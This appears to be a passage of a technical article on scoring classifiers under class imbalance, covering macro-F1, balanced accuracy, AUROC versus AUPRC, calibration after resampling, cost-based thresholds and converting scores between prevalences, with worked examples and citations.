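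Macro-F1 can be calculated with two formulas. The usual one averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the second averages precision and recall across classes and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) prove in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can exceed it by up to 0.5. The scores diverge when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. In one of their examples, a classifier gets only 200 of 10,200 cases right. One class has 100% recall and 1% precision, and the other has 1% recall and 100% precision. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the usual macro-F1 is 0.02. The second formula gives 0.50 because average precision and average recall are both about 50%.

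The formulas can also rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst applied random guessing to 1,000 simulated two-class data sets split 95% to 5%, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.69. They recommend the mean of the F1 scores and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

### Five cases in a class

Weighting every class equally also gives a lot of influence to classes with few test cases. Suppose the law firm tests its 20-subject classifier on about 500 e-mails. The three largest subjects have about 250, 100 and 60 e-mails, and each of the other seventeen has about five. One more error on a subject with five e-mails lowers its recall by 20 percentage points and balanced accuracy by one point, while one more error on the largest subject lowers balanced accuracy by 0.02 points.

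If true recall is 80% in every subject, balanced accuracy will typically be within about 7 points of 80%, and accuracy on the same e-mails within about 3.5 points. Balanced accuracy is therefore fairer to rare subjects but about twice as noisy as accuracy.

The recall of a single rare subject is of little use without a confidence interval. The usual approximation fails here because it gives an interval of zero width for five correct out of five. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100% for five out of five and from 38% to 96% for four out of five.

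A subject with no test e-mails has no defined recall, so the evaluator has to leave it out of the average or assign it a value. Opitz and Burst set undefined scores to zero, which would give a perfect classifier a macro-F1 of 0.95 if the test set covered only 19 of its 20 subjects.

One response is to report results for groups of classes. *GazeLT* (2025), a study of disease classification in chest X-rays, reports accuracy separately for head, medium and tail diseases on its balanced test set, and balanced accuracy on its natural test set. If the law firm pools its seventeen rare subjects and the classifier gets 70 of their 85 e-mails right, recall for the group is 82%, with a Wilson interval from 73% to 89%. That interval is narrow enough to compare the group's recall with recall for the three large subjects. But the classifier could also reach 82% by making no errors in fourteen subjects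 and missing every e-mail in the other three, so the counts for individual subjects still belong in an appendix.

These intervals assume that the test cases are independent. Five e-mails from one thread are likely to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than five from different threads. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) examines this problem for recall, MCC, micro-F1 and macro-F1. A common solution is the cluster bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws whole threads at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. This also works for scores such as macro-F1 that have no simple interval formula, but it cannot make up for a tiny sample. If a subject has only five test e-mails and all were classified correctly, every redrawn sample that contains any of them will show 100% recall for that subject.

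### Thresholds chosen to maximise a score

The thresholds that maximize F1 or MCC can shift a lot as events become very rare. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated a forecaster with fixed score distributions for events and non-events, and lowered only the prevalence, from 1% to one in a million. The best threshold rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 for F1, and from about 0.53 to 0.99 for MCC.

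Some of this movement is probably noise, since each simulated data set contained only 20 to 100 events. Calculated exactly from the two distributions, the best threshold for F1 is about 0.62 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.87 at one in a million. The derivation in the paper's appendix omits missed events from F1, but the threshold also rises as prevalence falls under the correct formula. The best threshold for balanced accuracy should be about 0.39 at every prevalence, but it ranged from 0.24 to 0.60 in the simulation, which is further evidence of noise.

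Nikolopoulos found similar movement in real credit data. The test set held 45,000 borrowers, 6.6% of whom had fallen seriously behind on their payments. Discarding defaulters until they made up only 0.1% of the set, while leaving the forecasts unchanged, gave these ranges:

| Score to maximise | Lowest best threshold | Highest best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
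| MCC | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Only 42 defaulters remained at the lowest prevalence, so these figures are noisy too. Even so, flagging borrowers who score above 0.16 is a very different lending policy from flagging only those who score above 0.71.

Nikolopoulos concludes that institutions should avoid F1 and MCC when setting alarms for very rare events, and proposes a score that depends only on recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F): R / (αF + 1 − α), where α determines how heavily false alarms count. However, a threshold that moves as events become rarer is not necessarily a fault. If a miss and a false alarm each do as much harm as before, it makes sense to flag only the higher-scoring cases. Nikolopoulos accepts this but argues that in fields such as credit regulation, the harm from a miss grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the event, which would keep the best threshold steady. Whether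 it does depends on the institution's losses, which neither the simulation nor the credit data measures.

Comparing models at the same fixed threshold can also be misleading. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares a new method with a baseline on diabetes data from a population with a higher prevalence than the training population. At a threshold of 0.5, the new method appeared to improve F1 by 0.089, with a confidence interval well above zero. The improvement disappeared when the baseline used a threshold chosen on the training population, because it had come only from the two methods flagging different numbers of people.

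### Matching the score to the question

Two summary scores may both be correct even when one improves and the other worsens. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adjusts a classifier to new class proportions. After a large shift, the adjustment increased accuracy and average precision but lowered average recall, because the classifier produced fewer false alarms for minority classes and found fewer of their cases. The adjustment suits someone who wants the most correct decisions overall, but it may not suit someone who needs to find cases in every class.

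| Question | Score | Class proportions needed in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all decisions will be right? | Accuracy | those of deployment |
| What share of the cases in this class will the classifier find? | Recall for the class | any, with enough cases in the class |
| What share of the cases it puts in this class will belong there? | Precision for the class | those of deployment |
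| How well does it find each class, counting all classes equally? | Balanced accuracy | any, with enough cases in every class |
| Does it find each class without too many false alarms, counting all classes equally? | Macro-F1 | those of deployment |
| How closely do its answers follow the true classes overall? | MCC | those of deployment |

The entries marked "any" apply only if the cases within each class resemble the cases in actual use. Evaluators can also get precision, F1 and MCC from a test set whose class proportions differ from those in use, by recalculating them from the error rates.

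Recall and precision for each class are usually the most useful scores for a lawyer or doctor, since a correct answer in one class rarely makes up for a miss in another. They can be reported in a table with the number of test cases in each class. In the three-class example, the table would show that the classifier finds 80% of Z cases and that 7.5% of the cases it labels Z belong there, whereas a macro-F1 of 0.53 would not show which class has the problem.

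## How should rankings, probabilities and error costs be scored?

Classifiers A and B give only a yes or no for each case, but most real classifiers produce scores. A lawyer may read e-mails in order of score until time runs out, while a doctor may tell a patient that the risk of a disease is 8%. A classifier can rank cases well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Someone also has to choose a threshold for flagging cases, and the right one depends on how serious each kind of error is.

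### Two curves and their areas

Suppose the firm's software ranks ten e-mails from most to least likely to be privileged, and the two that are privileged come second and fifth. As the threshold falls, the software flags one e-mail, then two, and eventually all ten. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at each threshold.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case in the class scores higher than a randomly chosen case outside it, with ties counting half. In the example, the two e-mails in the class and the eight outside it form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The e-mail in second place outranks seven of the eight outside the class and the one in fifth place outranks five, so AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

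The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. Evaluators usually estimate its area (AUPRC) with average precision, which is the mean of the precisions measured at the rank of each case in the class. Here those precisions are 1/2 and 2/5, so average precision is 0.45.

AUROC does not depend on class proportions, but average precision does. Baygin and colleagues scored 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeated each negative case 99 times to bring prevalence down to 1%. AUROC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence, so the chance level also fell, from 0.5 to 0.01. An average precision of 0.354 is therefore worse than chance on balanced data but about 35 times the chance level at 1% prevalence.

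### Why many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare classes

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because people misinterpret specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. For example, classifier A's false-positive rate of 5% puts it near the left edge of an ROC plot, where good classifiers sit. But at 1% prevalence only 15% of its flags are right, which a precision-recall plot shows directly.

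*VAE-Inf* (2026) still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim that AUPRC is the more informative measure in highly imbalanced settings. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

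### Which ranking mistakes count most

McDermott and colleagues reject the claim. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over thresholds, with one threshold placed at the score of each case in the class. If F is the false-positive rate at a threshold, q the share of all cases flagged there and π the prevalence, then

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/q.

The second formula holds because false positives make up (1 − π)F of all cases, and dividing by q gives their share of flagged cases. AUROC therefore weights every false positive equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking, where the software has flagged few cases.

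Swapping the first and second of the ten e-mails corrects one mistake, and swapping the fourth and fifth corrects another. Either swap raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81, but average precision rises from 0.45 to 0.70 with the first swap and only to 0.50 with the second. The second theorem proves that this pattern holds for any ranking.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the measure should depend on how people will use the ranking. A chemist who can test only a few candidate molecules cares about mistakes near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC is suitable. In cancer screening, the serious mistake is ranking a patient with cancer low, and AUPRC gives such mistakes the least weight. They recommend AUROC for screening, and for comparing models when no particular use is in mind. But AUROC is only a partial solution for screening, because it weights all mistakes equally, and low-ranking ones should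 count for more.

Imbalance still affects how much weight AUPRC gives to the top of the ranking. Suppose the error rates of A and B came from two thresholds of one classifier. On balanced data, the classifier would flag 47.5% of cases at A's threshold and 30.1% at B's, so a false positive would count 1.6 times as much at B's threshold. At 1% prevalence, it would flag 5.9% and 0.8%, and a false positive would count 7.3 times as much at B's. The order of two classifiers on AUPRC can therefore reverse when only the class proportions change.

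Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also defend AUROC. They write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and mixes ranking quality with prevalence. They accept that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. Saito and Rehmsmeier's warning is compatible with this defence because it concerns what readers infer about false alarms from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with choosing between models.

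### Groups with different prevalence

Choosing models by AUPRC can also favour one group of people over another. Suppose a model ranks patients from two groups together, the disease is much rarer in one group, and the model's probabilities are accurate for that group. McDermott and colleagues show in their third theorem that, as prevalence in that group approaches zero, the correction to the ranking that would raise AUPRC the most almost certainly involves two patients from the other group.

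They tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly changing the ranking to improve either AUROC or AUPRC. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally. Improving AUPRC mostly helped the higher-prevalence group, and in one version of the simulation the ranking within the lower-prevalence group got worse.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained many models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. They checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC ranked cases better in the higher-prevalence group than in the other, and whether this tendency was stronger than for AUROC. Results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more clearly when the prevalences differed more. The correlation between the difference in prevalence and the size of this effect was 0.905,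 but it comes from only eight comparisons, none with a prevalence ratio close to the simulation's five to one.

### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Average precision is hard to compare between test sets or between months. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fraud detector whose AUPRC fell while fraud also became rarer, so the AUPRC alone could not show whether the detector had got worse.

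Their solution is to choose a reference prevalence π₀ and calculate precision at every threshold as if the test set had that prevalence:

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

Average precision is then calculated as usual. On a set of card payments of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the formula gave almost the same results as averaging over 1,000 random subsamples with the chosen proportions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same adjustment for F1.

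The reference prevalence affects which model ranks first. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets. On the four datasets with a prevalence below 1%, rankings by average precision at a reference of 50% were closer to rankings by AUROC than to those by ordinary average precision. A reference of 50% gives false alarms far less weight than they would have in use. Siblini and colleagues recommend realistic values, such as the historical average to monitor a system, or the lowest prevalence expected in use to anticipate the worst case.

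### A fixed amount of reviewing time

People can often review only a limited number of cases. When that limit is a known number, K, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) matches the problem to two metrics. Precision at K is the share of the K highest-scoring cases that are true cases, and recall at K is the share of all true cases that are among those K. On a given test set, both equal the number of true cases found divided by a constant, so they always rank classifiers in the same order.

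Suppose a reviewer has time to check 80 of 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence. Classifier B flags about 80 cases, including 60 of the 100 true ones. Classifier A flags 585, and a random 80 of those would include about 12 true cases. If A also produced scores, the reviewer could start with the highest-scoring cases and would probably find more. On a balanced test set of the same size, 80 flags from A would include about 76 true cases and 80 from B would include nearly 80, so most of the difference would disappear.

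*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead maximizes recall subject to a limit on the share of flags that are false. If the limit is 25%, A and B both meet it on balanced data, and A is chosen for its higher recall of 90%. At 1% prevalence, 84.6% of A's flags are false, compared with 24.8% of B's, so only B meets the limit.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

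A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% belong to the class. Ranking measures can't detect poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, although even women at extremely high risk would then seem safe.

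Baygin and colleagues made three versions of the same predictions, one calibrated, one too cautious and one too extreme. All three had an AUROC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after grouping cases by predicted probability. It was 0.013 for the calibrated version and about 0.1 for the other two.

Probabilities calibrated at one prevalence will be wrong at another. Suppose a model calibrated on balanced data gives an e-mail a probability of 0.80 of being privileged. The odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Since the two classes were equally common, these odds come entirely from the e-mail's content. If only 1% of e-mails are privileged when the model is used, the odds before looking at the content are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4/99, which is a probability of 4/103, or about 0.04.

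| Probability on balanced data | Correct probability at 10% prevalence | Correct probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the class proportions change but the distribution of e-mails within each class does not. It doesn't change how the e-mails are ranked, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

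Evaluators have to check calibration at the class proportions found in deployment. On a balanced test set, a model that is perfectly calibrated for 1% prevalence will appear to give probabilities that are far too low, because about 80% of the e-mails it scores at 0.04 will be privileged.

Class proportions also affect the Brier score, a common overall measure of predicted probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Giving every case a probability equal to the prevalence scores 0.25 on balanced data and about 0.01 at 1% prevalence. A Brier score of 0.02 would therefore be excellent on the balanced set, but at 1% prevalence it is worse than the score from giving every case a probability of 1%.

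### What rebalanced training data does to probabilities

Balancing the classes before training makes a model's predicted probabilities reflect the wrong prevalence. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) found that logistic regression models trained this way ranked patients no better than models trained on the original data and strongly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome. If a model overestimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors may refer patients for specialised surgery too quickly.

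In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of model trained on original and class-balanced versions of ten clinical datasets, covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the classes by duplicating rare cases (oversampling), discarding common ones (undersampling) or creating artificial rare cases with SMOTE. The test data kept their original proportions. With balanced training data, AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

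The odds calculation predicts most of the miscalibration in the following examples. The calibration intercept measures, in log-odds, how far a model's probabilities are off overall. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high. A model trained on equally sized classes but otherwise calibrated should have an intercept in use equal to the natural logarithm of π/(1 − π).

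| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Predicted intercept after rebalancing | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 |

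The prior correction should remove most of the error for these models, but it wouldn't work in every case. In a model of deaths in intensive care, oversampling gave an intercept of −0.91, whereas the calculated value was −3.03. Training on the original proportions doesn't guarantee calibration either. A model of cardiovascular deaths trained that way had an intercept of −3.30.

SMOTE is harder to correct because its artificial cases change the rare class itself as well as its share of the data. When Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the prior correction to models trained with SMOTE on five public datasets, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibration, which fits a new mapping from scores to probabilities on held-out real data, reduced the error to 0.026.

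Liu found that undersampling did the most harm. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a second sample of the same size gave almost the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the wrong prevalence.

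Developers can easily overlook the harm that resampling does to calibration. In Liu's experiments, F1 rose slightly after every kind of resampling, although calibration got worse. Intharah and colleagues surveyed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and found that none reported a calibration measure. They also cite simulations in which recalibration did not always restore calibration, so it may not work for other models as it did for Liu's.

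### Rebalanced training and false alarms

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, compared different shares of unsafe requests in the training data for a classifier that blocks such requests to chatbots in Taiwan. They trained one version on data with 7.18% unsafe requests, similar to the share in real conversations, and two on roughly balanced data. The test set had 665 requests, 20% of them unsafe.

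| Training data | Requests | Recall | False-positive rate | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.970 |
| Balanced, with some artificial unsafe requests | 2,336 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.950 |
| Balanced, without artificial requests | 1,078 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.952 |

The version trained on data with 7.18% unsafe requests raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most unsafe requests, as expected when unsafe requests are rare in training. F1 was similar for all three versions (0.956 to 0.965), but at 7.18% prevalence the same error rates would give a precision of about 97% for the first version and 89% for the second.

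These figures are weak evidence about training proportions. The test set had 532 safe requests, so the false-positive rates correspond to one, five and nine false alarms, and the difference between the first two versions could easily be due to chance. When Chu and colleagues varied the threshold, the first version kept higher precision than the second at most levels of recall, so the choice of threshold does not fully explain the difference. But the first version also had seven times as much training data as the second, which might explain the difference just as well as the proportions do.

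### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN, both measured relative to the right decision. If a case has probability p of belonging to the class, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues give this threshold for a model that helps doctors choose between conservative and more extensive surgery for ovarian tumours. It means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations.

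Prevalence does not appear in the formula because it is already part of a calibrated probability. If the probabilities are uncalibrated, the threshold can be badly wrong. Suppose a model learned from balanced data and prevalence in use is 1%. A case the model scores at 10% then has an actual probability of about 0.1%, so the doctor who means to accept nine false alarms for each true case would accept about 890 for each true case at that threshold. The correct threshold on the model's uncorrected probabilities would be about 92%.

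Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 generally does not account for error costs. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a threshold on simulated data with 10% prevalence, where a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold that maximised F1 had the highest cost of the five, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 279.5 for the threshold chosen to minimise cost.

### Net benefit

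Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale. For N cases and a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of misses. The table applies the formula to 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence and compares A and B with reviewing every case. Each score is the number of true cases found minus the deduction for false alarms, so reviewing no cases always scores zero.

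| One miss is as bad as | A | B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −9 | 56 | −1,880 |
| 16 false alarms | 59 | 59 | −519 |
| 50 false alarms | 80 | 60 | −98 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 89.5 | 60 | 90 |

At 1% prevalence, A beats B only if finding one more true case is worth more than about 16 false alarms. If it's worth fewer than 5.5 false alarms, A is worse than having no classifier. If it's worth more than about 940, the firm should review everything.

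For any prevalence, A is better than B if

C_FN / C_FP > 0.16 × (1 − π)/π,

where 0.16 is the difference between their false-positive rates divided by the difference in recall, 4.8/30. On balanced data, A is better unless a false alarm is more than about six times as bad as a miss. Class proportions alone therefore can't determine the better classifier, even when the test set matches deployment exactly. The reversal of the F1 scores of A and B at about 8.6% prevalence shows only where F1 changes its preference.

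Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, calculated the same kind of break-even point for two models that detect defects in drone photographs of power lines. The smaller model never classified a defective part as normal, but it raised false alarms on 70% of normal parts. The larger one missed 63% of defects and raised false alarms on 0.6% of normal parts. In the test set, where 37.9% of the parts were defective, the smaller model had the lower total error cost if a missed defect counted as more than 1.8 false alarms. At 1% prevalence, the break-even point was about 109 false alarms.

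These figures count only definite answers. The smaller model declined to judge 20% of the defective parts and 26% of the normal ones, leaving people to inspect them. If each inspection costs as much as a false alarm, the break-even points rise to 2.7 and about 148. Zhang and colleagues note that defects are far rarer on real production lines than in their test set, so the figure of 1.8 would be a poor guide to choosing a model for routine inspections.

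### When the costs are uncertain

People rarely know exactly how bad a miss is. The Brier score doesn't require them to, because it averages over every possible threshold from 0 to 1 with equal weight. But the upper half of that range applies only when a false alarm is worse than a miss, which few doctors or lawyers would consider realistic. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over such a range.

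A range may be enough to choose a classifier. Suppose the law firm's partners agree that releasing a privileged e-mail is between 20 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. For a client with 1% privileged e-mails, the break-even point is 16, so A is better throughout that range. For a client with 0.1%, the break-even point is about 160, so B is better throughout.

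## Can a score from one set of proportions be converted to another?

A law firm with one client whose mail is 1% privileged and another whose mail is 0.1% privileged would rather not label a new test set for each. It may be able to convert its old scores, depending on which ones it kept. It can't convert an F1 of 0.75 on balanced data without more information, because classifiers with different error rates can have the same F1. Classifier B has that score with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and another classifier has it with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. At 1% prevalence, B's F1 is 0.67 and the other classifier's is 0.06.

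Recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F) are enough, because every score from a two-class confusion matrix follows from these two rates and the prevalence π. A published precision also works if the paper gives recall and the prevalence in its test set, since Bayes' rule can be run backwards:

F = R × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision.

Rounding can make this conversion unreliable. B's precision on balanced data is 99.67%, which many papers would print as 1.00. A printed precision of 1.00 is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to 0.3%, and so with a precision of anywhere from 67% to 100% at 1% prevalence.

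### One test set for every prevalence

Brabec and colleagues use this kind of conversion to argue against matching the test set to the deployment proportions. A test set that measures the two rates precisely can be used for every client, and nobody has to guess a future prevalence before labelling starts.

They suggest plotting the calculated precision against prevalence, on a logarithmic scale so that 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are evenly spaced. Their name for the plot is the positive-prevalence precision (P³) curve. Their own example is a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Here are some points from its curve, next to those for A and B:

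| Prevalence | A | B | Brabec's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.7% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 75.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 23.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 5.7% |

Each curve describes one threshold. Repeating the calculation at every threshold turns an ROC curve into the precision-recall curve for a chosen prevalence. Brabec and colleagues recommend similar plots for F1 and AUPRC, which would show readers where the ranking of two classifiers reverses.

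### How far off the calculated precision can be

The accuracy of the calculated precision depends on the accuracy of the measured recall (R) and false positive rate (F). If there are x cases outside the class for each case inside it, precision is 1 / (1 + x × F/R). Only the ratio of the two rates affects the result, so the error in each rate matters in proportion to the rate's size.

Brabec and colleagues bound the gap between the highest and lowest possible precision, given the confidence intervals for F and R. The highest precision combines the lowest F with the highest R, and the lowest precision does the opposite. The gap is small when the class is very common or very rare, and peaks in between. They prove that even at its peak, the gap is no wider than the larger of the two rates' coefficients of variation, which they define as the half-width of a rate's confidence interval divided by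 the rate. (The term usually refers to the standard deviation divided by the mean.)

Suppose recall is 60%, give or take 6 points, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.01 points. Each margin is a tenth of its rate, so the range for precision is at most 10 points wide at any prevalence. If the margin on the false-positive rate is instead 0.05 points, it is half the rate, and the bound rises to 50 points. The exact worst case is 31 points, at a prevalence of about 0.145%, where precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. If the intervals for the two rates each have 95% confidence, the range for precision has at least 90% confidence, because both intervals have to be right.

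For a low false-positive rate, the relative margin depends almost entirely on how many false positives turn up in the test. A margin of 10% takes nearly 400 of them. Classifier A produces that many from about 7,300 cases outside the class, but B needs about 190,000. With 1,000 such cases, B makes about two false positives. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which leaves B's precision very uncertain even if its recall is known exactly:

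| Cases outside the class | B's false positives | B's precision at 1% prevalence | A's false positives | A's precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 46% to 96% | 50 | 12% to 20% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 66% to 83% | 500 | 14% to 17% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 73% to 78% | 5,000 | 15% to 16% |

In about one in seven test sets with 1,000 such cases, B would make no false positives, so its calculated precision would be 100% at every prevalence. The interval would still include a precision as low as 62% at 1% prevalence.

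Being able to convert scores is not in itself a reason to balance a test set. In a natural test set of 2,000 e-mails at 1% prevalence, B would flag about 16 e-mails, 12 of them correctly. This gives a 95% interval for precision of 48% to 93%, slightly narrower than the 46% to 96% from a balanced set of the same size. The balanced set gives a much narrower interval for recall, 57% to 63% compared with 36% to 81%.

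### What subsampling costs

An evaluator might instead reach the target proportions by discarding cases from whichever class, rare or common, is too large. Brabec and colleagues tested discarding common cases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, to pick out agamas, a kind of lizard, from the other classes in the validation set. Agamas made up 0.1% of the images, and the researchers wanted the precision-recall curve for a set with 1% agamas.

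They calculated it from the full set and also measured it on 30 reduced sets, each made by discarding other images at random until agamas made up 1% of those left. Each reduced set still had 5,000 images, but the curves varied considerably from one set to the next. This is because, at a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a reduced set contains only about five false positives, compared with about 50 in the full set.

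The experiment measures the noise that discarding adds. It can't test whether the curve from the full set is right, because every curve depends on the same 50 agamas and shares any error they introduce into recall. Random discarding doesn't bias the result, since Siblini and colleagues' subsamples agreed with the formula on average. Pendlebury and colleagues are right that a security team needs to know the precision at realistic proportions, but discarding labelled cases is a wasteful way to find it.

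### Converting a whole confusion matrix

With more than two classes, the evaluator first divides each row of the confusion matrix by its total. This gives the share of each true class that the classifier assigns to each class. Multiplying each row by its class's share in deployment then gives the confusion matrix expected in use, from which the evaluator can calculate any of the usual scores.

Suppose the firm tests a three-subject classifier on 100 e-mails about each subject:

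| True subject | Put in tax | Put in accounting | Put in catering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Accounting | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Catering | 1 | 4 | 95 |

The next client is a hotel company whose mail is 10% tax, 20% accounting and 70% catering. For 1,000 of its e-mails, the rows have to be multiplied by 1, 2 and 7:

| True subject | Put in tax | Put in accounting | Put in catering | Total |
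|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Accounting | 40 | 150 | 10 | 200 |
| Catering | 7 | 28 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 127 | 193 | 680 | 1,000 |

Precision for tax falls from 79% on the balanced set to 63%, accuracy rises from 83% to 90%, and macro-F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.81.

The two-class formula would get this wrong because it needs a single false-positive rate for tax. On the balanced set that rate is 10.5%, which gives a precision of 46%. At the hotel company, the rate is 5.2% because so much of the other mail is about catering. At an accountancy firm with 10% tax, 70% accounting and 20% catering, it would be 15.8% and precision would be 36%. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) give an example in which one class's false-positive rate moves from 1/8 to 3/16 although the classifier has not changed. With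 several classes, they treat the full rows as the rates that carry over.

Evaluators can get the same result by weighting the test cases. Each case's weight is its class's share in deployment divided by that class's share in the test set, so a catering e-mail counts 2.1 times and a tax e-mail 0.3 times. The weights also work for scores that aren't computed from a confusion matrix, such as average precision and the Brier score.

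Large weights magnify chance errors, and a long tail makes this worse. Suppose the firm tests its 20-subject classifier on 50 e-mails per subject. In use, the largest subject makes up half the mail and a rare one makes up 1%. If the classifier finds 80% of the rare subject's e-mails and assigns no others to it, its calculated precision on that subject is 100%. If it also assigns just one of the 50 e-mails from the largest subject to the rare one, that error counts as 1% of all mail and precision drops to 44%. A second such error lowers it to 29%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) recommends labelled data with equal numbers per class when nothing is known about the future shares. But when the evaluator knows which classes will be common, those classes need more test cases, even if the aim is to learn about the rare ones.

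### The condition behind the conversion

All of these calculations, like the correction of predicted probabilities, assume label shift, meaning that only the class proportions may change. Lipton and colleagues prove that the confusion rates then stay exactly the same. This is because a classifier's output depends only on the e-mail, so if privileged e-mails in use resemble those in the test set, the classifier will flag the same share of them.

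*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that reweighting a data set by class always meets the condition for conversion, because it doesn't change the distribution within each class. The converted score is therefore a correct estimate for an imaginary population that differs from the test set only in its class proportions. It may not be correct for the real population, where the distribution within each class may also differ.

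Whether a score can be converted depends largely on how the evaluator chose the test cases. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, say that examples must be chosen only by their class and not by their other features. Discarding non-privileged e-mails at random meets this requirement because it changes only their number. A medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease can also meet it, provided both groups are representative.

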